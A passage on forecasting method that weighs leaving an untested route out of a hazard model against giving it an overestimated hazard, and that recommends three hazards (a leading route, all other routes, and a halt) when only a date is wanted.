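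A forecaster who leaves a route out is still assuming that its hazard is zero. Suppose route B's true hazard is 0.04. Ignoring the halt, any estimate above zero and up to about 0.107 gives a more accurate ten-year figure than leaving B out, so she could overestimate B's hazard by a factor of two and a half and still improve the forecast.

But if B's true hazard is only 0.005, a guess of 0.04 makes the ten-year figure ten points too high, while leaving B out makes it two points too low. The dispute therefore depends on whether people overestimate untested routes. They may well, because vivid plans and finely divided lists both raise estimates, and 0.04 is close to the highest hazard for B that is consistent with seventy years without success. These are good reasons to lower the guess. Halving it to 0.02 gives a ten-year figure of 70% without a halt, which is only about five points off whether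 B's true hazard is 0.04 or 0.005.

A forecaster who wants only a date usually needs just three hazards: one for the leading route, one for all other routes combined and one for a halt. Giving the other routes separate hazards is worthwhile only when someone's decision depends on the split, as a route B funder's does. The forecaster can publish a plain trend forecast next to her own and score both each year, but the trend forecast will look better until one of these events occurs.
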